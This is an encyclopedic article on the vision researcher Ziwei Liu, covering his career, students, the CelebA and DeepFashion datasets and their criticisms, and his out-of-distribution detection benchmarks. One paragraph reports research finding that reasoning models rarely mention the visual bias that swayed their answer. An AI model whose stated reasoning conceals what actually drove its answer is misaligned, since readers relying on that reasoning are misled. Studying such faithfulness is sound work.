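# Ziwei Liu: career and research in computer vision

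## Education, posts, collaborators and students

Ziwei Liu (刘子纬) is a computer vision researcher and associate professor at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. He became known for his large labelled image datasets and now works mostly on generating video and 3D scenes. His work is relevant to AI safety chiefly because part of it concerns out-of-distribution detection, which identifies inputs unlike a model's training data so that people know when the model's answers are unreliable.

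Computer vision is the branch of AI concerned with extracting information from images and video. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units. Training adjusts the units' settings until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. A dataset is a collection of examples for training or testing a network, and a label is the correct answer for an example, such as "smiling" for a photograph of a face. A benchmark is a fixed set of test data, with rules and scores, for comparing methods. Pre-training means training a network first on a broad task with plenty of data. Fine-tuning means training it further on the narrower task it is intended for, which usually takes far fewer examples.

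Several researchers publish under the name Ziwei Liu, so it is easy to credit him with other people's papers. The bibliography *Ziwei Liu*, which uses his ORCID (a permanent number that identifies a researcher), lists at least 419 papers from 2014 to 2025. A couple of these, on recognising gestures and activities with visible light, look out of place and may be a namesake's. On most of the recent papers, Liu is one of many authors and is listed last, which in this field is usually the supervisor's place.

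### Career

Where Liu took his first degree is uncertain, since his biographies start with the doctorate. The oldest talk he lists in *Awards* is one in Chinese from 2013, on segmenting microscope images in pathology, at the Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST) in Wuhan. The date would fit a final-year student, so he probably took the degree at HUST, but one talk is weak evidence.

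From 2013 to 2017, Liu was a doctoral student in the Multimedia Laboratory (MMLab) of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). He names Xiaoou Tang and Xiaogang Wang as his advisers. Tang also founded SenseTime (HKU, *A Quest for Machine Vision Intelligence*, 2021), an AI company dating from 2014 whose work includes face recognition, video analysis and autonomous driving. Wang had been a master's student in the same laboratory a decade earlier. Liu's doctoral work produced CelebA and DeepFashion, datasets of faces and clothes that other researchers still use.

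As a student, Liu also interned at Microsoft Research and Google Research. In 2014 he spoke at SIGGRAPH Asia, a computer graphics conference, about burst denoising, which combines several photographs taken in quick succession into one cleaner picture. Liu says that his work went into Microsoft Pix, a phone camera app, and Google Clips, a small camera that started recording automatically.

CUHK MMLab's *Alumni* lists him as a postdoctoral researcher with Stella Yu at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017 and 2018, then back at CUHK as a research fellow with Dahua Lin until 2020. The works it credits to him include a paper on long-tailed recognition, the problem of learning from data in which a few classes have most of the examples and many classes have only a handful. His version of the problem was "open", meaning that the test images could also show classes absent from training.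 The paper won a prize in Hong Kong in 2019 and is an early sign of his interest in kinds of input a model was not trained on.

Liu moved to NTU in 2020 with a Nanyang Assistant Professorship. He has since become an associate professor, apparently between late 2024 and October 2025, and the best guess is the first half of 2025. MMLab@NTU's *The Team* still lists his old title on a page that includes a student's fellowship from November 2024. His own website, where the latest news is from June 2025, lists the new title, as does PSTA's *Young Scientist Award 2025* (2025), the citation for one of Singapore's President's Science and Technology Awards. The early limit is less certain than the late one because university team pages are often out of date.

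In the second half of 2025, Liu founded Ropedia in Singapore with two researchers from his laboratory, Zhaoxi Chen, the chief executive, and Fangzhou Hong, the chief technology officer. Liu is chief scientist and has kept his post at NTU, ChannelLife reports. The company collects video of people doing things and turns it into datasets for training robots, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its Xperience-10M dataset has 10,000 hours of first-person video with sound, depth, body motion and language descriptions. Chen, who has a commercial interest in the claim, argues that internet text trained the last generation of AI and that machines acting in the physical world will need human experience on the same scale. Ropedia's bet on data is very similar to the one Liu made as a student.

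### The laboratories

Liu's group at NTU, MMLab@NTU, is an offshoot of CUHK's MMLab, the Hong Kong laboratory where he trained, and calls it a sister laboratory. The NTU group began on 1 August 2018, two years before Liu arrived. Its director, Chen Change Loy, was a research assistant professor at CUHK's MMLab from 2013 to 2018, almost exactly the years of Liu's doctorate there. Xingang Pan, another professor in the group, took his doctorate at CUHK under Tang. CUHK's MMLab lists Liu's professorship at NTU as time spent at MMLab. In 2026 the NTU group had around 40 members, including research staff and doctoral students, and worked on image and video generation, 3D content, models that combine vision with language, and robotics.

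Liu's papers also list S-Lab as an affiliation. NTU set up this university laboratory in 2020 with a wider remit than MMLab@NTU's, covering language processing, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and distributed computing as well as vision. NTU's page *S-Lab for Advanced Intelligence* lists Loy as principal investigator. The two laboratories overlap heavily, and all four other team members on that page are also on MMLab@NTU's staff list. But S-Lab's output includes work by other NTU researchers on subjects far from Liu's, such as scheduling jobs on computing clusters.

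S-Lab's funding is harder to establish. The lab describes partnerships with "academic, industry, and government organizations" but names no funder. SenseTime is the obvious candidate, since many of the people around Liu have ties to it. Tang founded the company, and Lin, Liu's host in his second period at CUHK, directed a joint laboratory of CUHK and SenseTime. SenseTime also has a talent programme with NTU in which, it says, candidates have supervisors from both the university and the company. These ties make a SenseTime role in S-Lab plausible, but they don't show that the company funds it.

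### Collaborators

Loy has been Liu's most regular collaborator. In 2017 they were on the team that won the DAVIS challenge, a contest in separating moving objects from the rest of a video. Tang was also on the team, as was Ping Luo, an older student of Tang and Wang who later became a professor at the University of Hong Kong. At NTU, Loy and Liu have written together about editing faces, generating pictures of people and capturing human movement.

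The two also worked with Kaiyang Zhou, a postdoctoral researcher at NTU until 2023 and then an assistant professor at Hong Kong Baptist University. Zhou studied domain generalisation, which means training a model to work on kinds of images it has not seen, such as sketches when it was trained only on photographs. He was the first author of a 2022 survey of the problem, with Liu second and Loy last.

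Zhou also led two papers that year on prompt learning, with Liu as last author. Both use models that match pictures to text. To classify pictures with such a model, a user normally writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the phrase that fits best. Small changes in wording can affect accuracy considerably. Zhou and his co-authors kept the model fixed and replaced the hand-written words around the class name with numbers that the system learns from a few labelled examples. The learned numbers worked better for the classes in those examples than for new classes, so the second paper, known as CoCoOp, adjusts them to each picture. According to Liu's list of honours, CoCoOp was among the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022.

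Liu's work with Dahua Lin has moved towards 3D and video. Both co-authored the paper on OmniObject3D, a dataset of scanned objects, which was a candidate for the best paper award in 2023 at CVPR, the largest computer vision conference. Lin, Liu and Yu Qiao, a former postdoctoral researcher at CUHK's MMLab, were later the last-listed authors on several papers about generating and evaluating video. Liang Pan, who was a postdoctoral researcher at NTU until 2023 and then moved to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, worked with Liu on 3D perception. The list of S-Lab papers in NTU's *Publications* includes studies they co-authored on human figures, laser scans of streets, and how well 3D classifiers work on corrupted input. Pan and Liu were still co-authors in 2026, on a dataset of people doing tasks in real homes.

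Most of these people studied or worked at the same Hong Kong laboratory or its Singapore offshoot, and a fair number have gone on to SenseTime or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Liu's own career has stayed unusually close to this group of institutions, with his year at Berkeley the main exception.

### Students

Identifying Liu's students takes some care because the professors of MMLab@NTU share one team page, which does not show who supervises each student.

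Ziqi Huang names Liu as her supervisor. She came first in her undergraduate class at NTU and published with him on editing photographs of faces through conversation before beginning her doctorate in August 2022. She researches image and video generation, particularly how to measure the quality of the results. She has held a Google PhD Fellowship (2023) and an Apple fellowship for doctoral students in AI (2025).

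Liu and Loy shared two other students, Yuming Jiang and Zhongang Cai, according to the list of Loy's former students in MMLab@NTU's *Team*. Both finished in 2024. Jiang wrote his thesis on controllable image and video synthesis, held a Google PhD Fellowship from 2022 and joined Alibaba's DAMO Academy as a research scientist. Cai went to SenseTime. The list gives his thesis the same title as another student's, on recovering 3D objects. This may well be a mistake, since his work with Liu was mostly about people. He was first author of HuMMan (2022), a dataset of human bodies in motion that combines data from several kinds of sensor.

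The evidence that Liu supervised six more students is circumstantial but fairly strong. Zhaoxi Chen, Fangzhou Hong, Jiawei Ren, Jingkang Yang, Bo Li and Yuanhan Zhang appear on the shared team page, and none is on Loy's. Pan is an unlikely supervisor for at least the first three, because he only finished his own doctorate in 2021, when they were already winning fellowships at NTU. Each of the six has also led papers on which Liu is the last author.

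Chen won the most awards of the group as a student. He wrote one of his early papers, on changing the lighting on a person in a video, with Liu alone. He won a fellowship from the national programme AI Singapore in 2021 and one from Meta in 2023. MMLab@NTU reports that his thesis, on generating 3D objects from several kinds of input, won his college's prize for an outstanding thesis in 2026, and that NTU also gave him its PhD Medal of Honour. Hong, his co-founder at Ropedia, had a Google PhD Fellowship from 2021 and was first author of AvatarCLIP, a method that makes and animates a 3D figure from a written description.

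Ren won the AI Singapore fellowship in the same year as Chen and a Google fellowship in 2022. His papers with Liu include one on predicting quantities when some values are rare in the training data and another on recognising 3D shapes from damaged scans. Yang worked on scene graphs, which record what is in every region of a picture and how those things relate, and co-authored Zhou's prompt learning papers. Li, another AI Singapore fellow, studied networks that send each input through only some of their parts, and argued that this design helps them generalise to unfamiliar kinds of images. Zhang built a benchmark that tests pre-trained vision models across a wide range of subjects.

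The university and the company have begun to recruit some of the same people. Tianqi Liu, a HUST graduate who works as a researcher at Ropedia, says he will start a doctorate under Ziwei Liu in autumn 2026.

### Honours

Liu received the Young Researcher Award of the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), his first notable personal honour, in the year he finished his doctorate. His biographies often mention the award but never include the reason for it.

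In 2023 MIT Technology Review named him one of its Innovators under 35 for Asia Pacific. Innovators Under 35's *Ziwei Liu* (2023) attributes the choice to his role in AI-driven mixed reality, which blends computer-generated scenes with the physical world, and highlights the HuMMan capture system. NTU described the award as one for generative AI, in the "Pioneers" category. Much of NTU's *2023 MIT Technology Review Innovators under 35 (Asia Pacific)* (2023) matches the magazine's entry nearly word for word, so the two are effectively one source. Both credit Liu with "revolutionary changes" to games, films and education without giving an example.

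Liu received the Asian Young Scientist Fellowship in August 2024. According to MMLab@NTU, the committee recognised his contribution to mixed reality and wanted to support further work on high-quality reconstruction of real scenes. That year he also shared the Everingham Prize, a computer vision award, with everyone else who made the CelebA dataset, for which it was given.

Singapore gave him its Young Scientist Award in October 2025 for contributions to generative AI, especially "how it perceives, understands and recreates the visual world around us". The award citation also credits him with the world's first deep neural network and database for analysing facial attributes, and with the first generative framework for synthesising video frames. Such citations are written to promote a winner, so their claims that something was "first" are the least reliable part. They also credit one person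 with the work of large teams. The HuMMan paper, for example, which the citation lists among his achievements, has fifteen authors. According to the citation, Liu wants to build what he calls "pocket universes", AI that runs on a person's own device and instantly generates moving 3D surroundings for them.

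## CelebA and DeepFashion, the datasets of his doctorate

Liu's two best-known datasets, CelebA (2015) and DeepFashion (2016), label each picture with many properties instead of a single class. Some labels are attributes, which record whether a face or garment has a property such as "smiling" or "striped". Others are landmarks, which mark points such as the corner of an eye or the end of a sleeve. Liu was the first author of both papers, which he wrote with Ping Luo and his two supervisors. Shi Qiu of SenseTime was also a co-author of the DeepFashion paper, and SenseTime paid for part of that work.

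*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014), the CelebA paper, explains the benefit of training a network on forty yes-or-no attributes instead of only the label "face", which puts very different pictures into one class without recording how they differ. It compares this method with older face detectors. A single detector had difficulty covering every kind of face, so engineers trained separate ones for front and side views. Attributes divide faces much more finely, with about a trillion possible combinations (2 to the power of 40). Each combination, such as a smiling face with a pointy nose and rosy cheeks, picks out a small set of faces that have a lot in common. To predict all the attributes, the network must learn features that it would not need just to recognize a face. When the team trained with fewer attributes, the network became much worse at finding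 faces.

### CelebA

CelebA has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, each labelled with 40 attributes and five facial landmarks. The photographs came from CelebFaces, an existing face recognition dataset, and a professional labelling company labelled them. The team trained its networks on about 8,000 of the people, trained the final classifiers on another 1,000 and tested the system on the last 1,000, so nobody in the test had appeared in training.

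The system first finds the face with a network called LNet. Earlier attribute systems needed training pictures with the face boxed or its landmarks marked by hand, but LNet needs only tags for the whole picture, such as "eyeglasses". The team pre-trained it on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, which helped it handle cluttered backgrounds, and then fine-tuned it on the attribute tags. The tags don't give the face's position, but the units that detect glasses or beards respond most strongly where those features appear, so averaging all the responses produces a map with a peak over the face. LNet does this twice, first to narrow the picture to the head and shoulders and then to the face. At a setting that allowed one false alarm per hundred images, it found 93% of faces, compared with 85% for an existing detector, Face++.

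A second network, ANet, turns the face into a list of numbers. The team pre-trained ANet to tell 8,000 people apart, using around twenty photographs of each, and then fine-tuned it on attributes. Recognising people is good preparation because traits such as nose shape stay the same in every photograph of a person. After pre-training alone, some of ANet's units already responded to gender or race, but its final layer was weaker on traits that change between photographs, such as expressions and hats.

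Simple classifiers called support vector machines then predict whether the face has each attribute. Each one learns a boundary between the descriptions of faces with and without its attribute. The system runs them on several overlapping crops of the face and averages the scores, which reduces the effect of small errors in locating the face.

The full system predicted 87% of attribute labels correctly on average. The closest rival, PANDA, also used neural networks. It scored 85% when the team gave it the true landmark positions, but 79% with automatically detected landmarks. FaceTracer, an older system with hand-designed features, scored 81% with the true landmarks. Without the pre-training on identities, Liu's system scored 83%, below PANDA's best result.

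These averages are less impressive than they look, because most of the attributes are rare. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) lists how often each label occurs in 10,136 of the images. In that sample, always guessing the more common answer for each attribute would be right about 79% of the time. If the test images are similar and the scores are plain accuracy, PANDA with automatic landmarks did no better than this guessing, and Liu's system had an error rate of about 13%, compared with about 21% for guessing.

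### DeepFashion

Clothes are harder to recognize than faces in some ways, because they fold, stretch and can be hidden by arms and bags. For *DeepFashion*, Liu, Luo and colleagues collected pictures from two shopping sites, Forever21 and Mogujie, and from Google Images, where they searched for 12,654 product names such as "animal print dress". After removing duplicates and unusable pictures, they had over 800,000 images. The dataset also includes more than 300,000 pairs of images showing the same garment in different poses or settings, such as a shop's photograph and a customer's.

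The product names also supplied the labels. The nouns became 50 categories, such as "dress", and the 1,000 most frequent adjectives became the attributes. Human annotators chose the category of each image and marked four to eight landmarks, including the ends of collars, sleeves and hems. But 1,000 attributes on hundreds of thousands of images were far too many to check by hand, so the team matched the attribute list against the text that came with each picture on the web. If the text contained "striped", the image got that label. Annotators then went quickly through the images for each attribute and removed false matches. This screening couldn't add the label to a striped shirt whose seller had not mentioned the stripes, so missing attributes are probably much more common than false ones.

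To show how the labels could be used, the team built a network, FashionNet. It first predicts each landmark's position and whether it is visible. It then takes the strongest responses from the area around each visible landmark and sets those for hidden landmarks to zero. This pooling step lets the network compare sleeve with sleeve and collar with collar even when the garment is bent or partly covered. It then combines these local features with features of the whole garment to predict the category and attributes.

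The image pairs train it to match garments. For a photograph x, another photograph x⁺ of the same item and a photograph x⁻ of a different item, the penalty is

max(0, m + d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻)),

where d is the distance between two descriptions and m is a fixed margin. The penalty is zero once the different item is further away than the same item by at least m.

The main test counted an answer as correct if the true category was among the network's top three predictions. FashionNet scored 82.58%, compared with 59.48% for DARN, the best earlier method. Clothing landmarks worked better than body parts or joints as a basis for features. The score fell to 75.34% when the team replaced the landmarks with detected body parts, and to 72.30% when they used body joints.

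The number of attributes mattered even more. FashionNet scored 47.38% when it learned from 100 attributes and 57.44% with 500, so it needed the full set of labels to beat the older DARN. This is the best evidence in either paper for rich labelling. Matching a customer's photograph to the shop's picture was still very hard. The right item was among FashionNet's first 20 results only 18.8% of the time.

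### Later uses

*Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) describes how researchers have used CelebA to recognise faces and attributes and to train programs that generate or edit faces. Two extensions from Liu's old laboratory, MMLAB, suit generating and editing. *CelebAMask HQ* adds hand-drawn outlines of 19 kinds of facial part and accessory. *CelebA Dialog* replaces yes-or-no labels with degrees, so that a smile can be slight or broad, and adds written descriptions for systems that edit a face through conversation.

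CelebA has also become a standard test for spurious correlations, which are patterns that usually hold in the training data but have no bearing on the answer. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network that has to identify blond hair can do well on average by using gender as a clue. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided the images into four groups by gender and hair colour and measured accuracy on the worst group. An ordinary network scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Its worst-group accuracy on the training images was 99.9%, so it had probably memorised the rare cases without learning what they had in common.

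To fix this, they trained the network on whichever group it currently did worst on. This alone changed nothing, because a network that has memorised every training picture already does well on every group in the training set. When they also stopped training early, before the network could memorise the pictures, accuracy on the worst group rose to 88.3% and average accuracy fell to 91.8%.

Jo, Kim and colleagues still used the test in October 2026. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, they reported worst-group accuracy of 47.7% for ordinary training and 90 to 91% for the best methods. The best methods have gained less than 3 points in seven years. Inconsistent labels may be one reason. When Wu and colleagues had two people label 1,000 CelebA images independently, the two disagreed about blond hair on 101, so some of the remaining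 "errors" may be correct answers.

Jo and colleagues also found that randomly flipping 30% of the training labels cut the worst-group accuracy of Sagawa and colleagues' method from 89.3% to 54.8%. The method focuses training on the group where the network's errors are largest, and wrong labels distort the measured errors.

More recently, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used CelebA to test whether models that write out their reasoning about a picture mention the clue that swayed their answer. The models rarely mentioned subtle visual clues, even when trained specifically to reason, and the CelebA results fitted this pattern. If gender had influenced a model's judgement of hair colour, someone reading its reasoning would probably not find out.

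### Criticisms

The best-documented problem with CelebA is the quality of its labels. Liu and his co-authors said only that a professional company had labelled the images, and gave no estimate of the labels' accuracy. In the experiment with two annotators, Wu and colleagues found that the annotators agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. On "high cheekbones", "pointy nose" and "oval face", they agreed about as often as they would have by tossing coins. Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA. Both pictures in a pair should have the same labels, but the labels for "pointy nose" conflicted in 860 pairs.

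They then checked the 12 more objective attributes against the agreed judgement of two people. The errors were very uneven:

| Attribute | Wrong when the label is "present" | Wrong when the label is "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Wearing necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% |
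| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |

The necklace figure is partly unfair to CelebA, because the checkers saw only the cropped face and the original annotators may have seen the whole photograph. The baldness figure is harder to excuse. Nearly half the people labelled bald are not bald, but the labels for this attribute are still right about 98% of the time overall because few people in CelebA are bald.

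Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) had earlier found, in *MAAD-Face*, that 85% of the CelebA labels they checked were correct. They checked equal numbers of "present" and "absent" labels for each attribute. Most of the mistakes were among the "present" labels, which are rarer in the full dataset, so the overall error rate is probably lower than 15%.

A network can also score well on a label that people can't agree on. Liu's system reached 87% on "high cheekbones". Park and He found that in CelebA this label correlates strongly with "smiling" (0.68, where 1 is a perfect match). Smiling raises the cheeks, so the company's annotators may have applied the label to many smiling people, and the network may have learned to do the same.

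Wu and colleagues corrected one attribute, "mouth slightly open", by combining hand labelling with classifiers that flagged doubtful images. The share of faces labelled as open-mouthed rose from 48% to 63%. Networks trained on the old labels scored about 94% when tested on those labels, but only 85 to 86% on the corrected ones. Training on the corrected labels raised the score to about 95%. Some of the drop comes from a more precise definition of an open mouth, for example when a straw is between the lips. Even so, the old score was a misleading measure of how well the networks did the task. The corrected labels are public, but they cover only one of the 40 attributes.

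"Attractive" is a different kind of problem because it has no right answer. The two annotators disagreed on it for 377 of 1,000 images. Park and He compared groups of faces with similar attributes. Among faces with mostly youthful, made-up or smiling features, the estimated chance of an "Attractive" label was 75% for women and 28% for men. Among faces with features such as grey hair, a double chin or facial hair, it was 6% for women and 10% for men. Women got the label more often overall, but their chance of getting it fell much more when they didn't look youthful. The second group contains few women, and Park and He don't claim that gender alone caused the difference. Their audit is still a good reason not to treat the label as a fact about a face, since a network trained to predict it learns the taste of unknown annotators.

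It is less clear whether the people in CelebA consented to being included. The terms in MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* state that the pictures came from the internet and that the laboratory neither owns them nor is responsible for their content. The dataset is for non-commercial use only, and the laboratory releases the identities only on request and for research. The terms don't give the people in the pictures a say. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021), which took some of its images from CelebA, reports that its team did not notify the people in them.

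Celebrity datasets have a legal defence in European data protection law, which makes an exception for personal data that people have made public themselves. *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set* (2023) relies on this exception for a collection of celebrity faces. It applies more clearly to a portrait that an actor posted than to a photograph that a stranger took. Illinois, however, requires consent for biometric data even when the images are public, according to *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023). Celebrities probably face less risk from CelebA than private people would, since their faces are already widely known, but being famous doesn't mean they agreed to have their noses and weight labelled.

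DeepFashion's main faults were in its design, and *DeepFashion2* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) helped to fix them. The new team included Luo, Wang and Tang, who had worked on the original dataset, but not Liu. The paper pointed out that DeepFashion labelled only one garment per image and used the same four to eight landmarks for every category, too few to capture the shape of a long coat. Some categories, such as "cardigan" and "coat", were also hard to tell apart, and half of all categories each had less than 0.5% of the images.

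DeepFashion2 has 491,000 images with 801,000 garments, and each of its 13 categories has its own set of landmarks, 23 on average and 39 for long-sleeved outerwear. Annotators also marked the exact outline of every garment. The dataset includes DeepFashion's pairs of customer and shop photographs but not its other images. It is better than DeepFashion for locating clothes and tracing their shape, but it has fewer categories and no list comparable to DeepFashion's 1,000 attributes, so it doesn't fully replace the original.

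### The Everingham Prize and the claim to be first

In 2024, the CelebA team won the PAMI Mark Everingham Prize, which is for "a selfless contribution of significant benefit" to other computer vision researchers. The IEEE PAMI Technical Committee, which awards the prize, asks nominators to address a contribution's impact, the effort behind it, its attention to the community's needs and how long it has been useful. CelebA was nine years old and still widely used, so it fit these criteria well. The citation credits the team with a "family of datasets" that sped up progress in generating images, a use not foreseen in the original paper. The listed criteria don't include label accuracy or consent, so the prize is not evidence against the criticisms above.

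The CelebA paper contradicts the claim in the PSTA citation for Liu's Young Scientist Award that he proposed the first deep network and database for facial attributes. It describes earlier deep learning work on attributes, including a 2013 paper on a "deep sum-product architecture" for analysing facial attributes by Luo, Wang and Tang, all Liu's co-authors on CelebA. It also describes PANDA, which used neural networks to recognise attributes of people and was one of the methods Liu compared with his own.

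The database was not the first either, since Liu and colleagues wrote that theirs was 20 times larger than the largest public one. A survey by Thom and Hand, which Wu and colleagues quote, makes a more defensible claim. It calls CelebA and LFWA, a smaller dataset from the same paper, the first face attribute datasets large enough to train deep networks effectively. The award citation also says that major deep learning platforms have incorporated the work. This is better supported, since TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, lists CelebA in its dataset catalogue.

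## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and his statements on safety

CelebA and DeepFashion have fixed lists of labels. A network trained with such a list assigns one of its labels to every picture, even when none fits. Liu began working on this problem at Berkeley and continued at NTU, where his group built one of the standard tests for it.

### Common, rare and unseen classes

In *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019), a prize-winning paper on long-tailed data, Liu, Zhongqi Miao of Berkeley and colleagues required one model to handle common, rare and unseen classes together. Liu and Miao contributed equally. Other researchers had mostly studied these as separate problems, but recognizing rare classes conflicts with detecting unseen ones. A model that has seen five pictures of a rare bird has to accept a sixth that looks somewhat different, but the more variation it accepts,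 the more likely it is to give that bird's name to a species it has never seen.

The team's network stores a centroid for each class, roughly the average description of the class's training pictures. It turns a new picture into a list of numbers, v_direct, and adds a second list, v_memory, which it mixes from the stored centroids. This lets a rare class borrow from common ones. To recognise a rooster, for example, the network borrowed features for bird heads, round shapes and dotted textures. The final description is

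v = (v_direct + e ⊗ v_memory) / γ,

where e controls how much of each borrowed feature to add, ⊗ multiplies two lists number by number, and γ is the distance from v_direct to the nearest centroid. If the picture is far from every centroid, γ is large, the description shrinks towards zero and no class gets a high probability. The system then treats the picture as showing an unseen class.

For one test, the team cut ImageNet down to 115,800 images, with between 5 and 1,280 for each of the 1,000 classes. An ordinary network was right 20.9% of the time overall and 0.4% of the time on the rarest classes, compared with 35.6% and 18.5% for the new one. When the test also included unseen classes, the new network scored 0.474 on the F-measure, which combines false alarms and misses into a score with a maximum of 1, and the best rival scored 0.374. The lead was much smaller in a similar test on photographs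 of places, 0.464 to 0.459. Borrowing features also caused some mistakes. The network mistook one picture for an airplane partly because it had borrowed features for nose and eye shapes.

### How detection works

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection only identifies inputs on which the model's answer is unreliable, and does not address rare classes. For example, if a classifier has learned from photographs of cats, dogs and horses, a photograph of a bicycle is a semantic shift because it belongs to none of those classes, so every available answer is wrong. A pencil sketch of a dog is a covariate shift because it looks unlike the training photographs, but "dog" is still the right answer.

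The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. The classifier gives each class a raw score z, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

If the raw scores for a picture are (4, 1, 0), their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the top probability is 54.6 / 58.3, or about 0.94. For a second picture with raw scores of (1.2, 1.0, 0.8), the top probability is about 0.40. A detector with a threshold of 0.8 accepts the first picture and rejects the second. Researchers call this method maximum softmax probability and still use it as a baseline.

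The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, so researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, which needs no threshold. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one. If three familiar pictures score 0.94, 0.85 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.70 and 0.40, the detector orders five of the six possible pairs correctly. It gets one pair wrong because the familiar picture at 0.60 scores below the unfamiliar one at 0.70. Its AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, while guessing would give 0.5. Most papers multiply the figure by 100.

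A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that any single threshold will work well. In this example, a threshold of 0.8 rejects a familiar picture along with both unfamiliar ones. Many papers therefore also report the share of unfamiliar inputs that get through when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

### Five overlapping tasks

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), on which Liu was the last of four authors, surveyed this research and found five closely related tasks that had developed in isolation. It distinguished the tasks by the kind of shift, the number of familiar classes, whether the system must also classify familiar inputs, and whether the system learns from a training set or receives all the data at once.

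| Task | What is familiar | What to detect | Must it classify familiar inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Whatever the user defines as normal, treated as a whole | Either kind of shift | No |
| Novelty detection | One or more training classes | Semantic shift | No |
| Open-set recognition | Several training classes | Semantic shift | Yes |
| OOD detection | Usually several training classes | Mainly semantic shift | Usually |
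| Outlier detection | The majority of a given collection | Either kind of shift | No |

Anomaly and novelty detection also differ in purpose. Anomaly detection is used to find things to remove, such as a faulty part in a factory, while novelty detection is used to find things to keep and learn from, such as a strange rock on another planet.

Open-set recognition and OOD detection are nearly the same task, but researchers set them up differently. In open-set recognition, they usually split one dataset, training on some classes and keeping the others as the unseen ones. In OOD detection, they train on a whole dataset and take the unfamiliar images from other datasets. They can also use extra training data, which is discouraged in open-set recognition. OOD detection also covers more kinds of problem.

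Whether a detector should flag covariate shift is more contentious, and the answer depends on how the detector is used. People normally want a classifier to recognise the sketched dog, but Yang and colleagues accept that a medical system may need to reject any image that differs from its training data, even if the disease is familiar.

### OpenOOD

The survey put the tasks into one framework. *OpenOOD*, a benchmark published in 2022, tested 35 methods from these fields with shared code. Jingkang Yang, probably one of Liu's students, was the first author, and Liu was the corresponding author.

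Earlier comparisons were unfair. Some researchers reported results only on the datasets where their method did well, and others prepared the images differently even when they used the same benchmark. Some tests had also become so easy that scores were above 99%, and a further gain of 0.2 points meant little.

OpenOOD has nine benchmarks: one for anomaly detection, four for open-set recognition and four for OOD detection. The OOD benchmarks divide the unfamiliar images into "near" sets, which differ from the training data mainly in what they show, and "far" sets, which also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, the near sets show other everyday objects, and the far sets include handwritten digits and textures. The team removed 1,207 pictures from one near set because the pictures showed CIFAR-10 classes.

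On the near sets for CIFAR-10, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 86.9. The best method, PixMix, reached 93.1 just by making the training pictures more varied. Methods that work on a finished classifier generally did no worse than those that need special training, which is useful because retraining a large network takes a lot of computation. The main weakness was that the team ran each method only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

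### Version 1.5

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the benchmark as *OpenOOD v1.5*, in a project led by Duke University. Liu was a middle author. The new version covers 40 methods and six benchmarks, and reports three training runs per method except on the full ImageNet. It also corrects an error in the first version, where some methods trained on unfamiliar images from the same classes as the test, which made the test much easier than real use.

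The two versions rank methods very differently. These are AUROC scores for the same type of network, ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet:

| Method | 2022, near | 2022, far | v1.5, near | v1.5, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 69.3 | 86.2 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ReAct (limits unusually strong responses inside the network) | 79.3 | 95.2 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| KNN (measures the distance to the most similar training images) | 80.8 | 98.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

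KNN had the best near score in 2022 but scores below the simple baseline in version 1.5. The most likely reason is that the test images changed almost completely, although the team also fixed bugs in the code. A lead of a few points on one benchmark is weak evidence that a method is better in general. Zhang and colleagues also found that no method performed best on all the datasets.

The best result on ImageNet, 82.16 near and 96.05 far, came from combining AugMix, which varies the training pictures, with ASH, which removes most of the responses in a late layer of the network. Bigger changes to the classifier helped less than expected. Two vision transformers, a newer type of network, classified familiar images better than ResNet-50 but were not clearly better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

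The most important addition was "full-spectrum" detection, which adds covariate-shifted pictures of familiar classes to the test. The detector should accept a blurry picture of a dog but reject a picture of an unknown animal. Most methods lost more than 10 points on the near sets. Maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0 to 60.8, and the best combination reached only 69.7. Many detectors apparently react to how a picture looks as much as to what it shows. In practice, they would often reject pictures that the classifier could have named correctly.

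### Familiar objects in the test images

Some test images meant to be unfamiliar contain objects the model was trained to recognize. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet, looking for objects from its 1,000 classes. They found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures. Sometimes a whole category overlapped, as with "hayfield" and the ImageNet class "hay". In other cases the object was in the background, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

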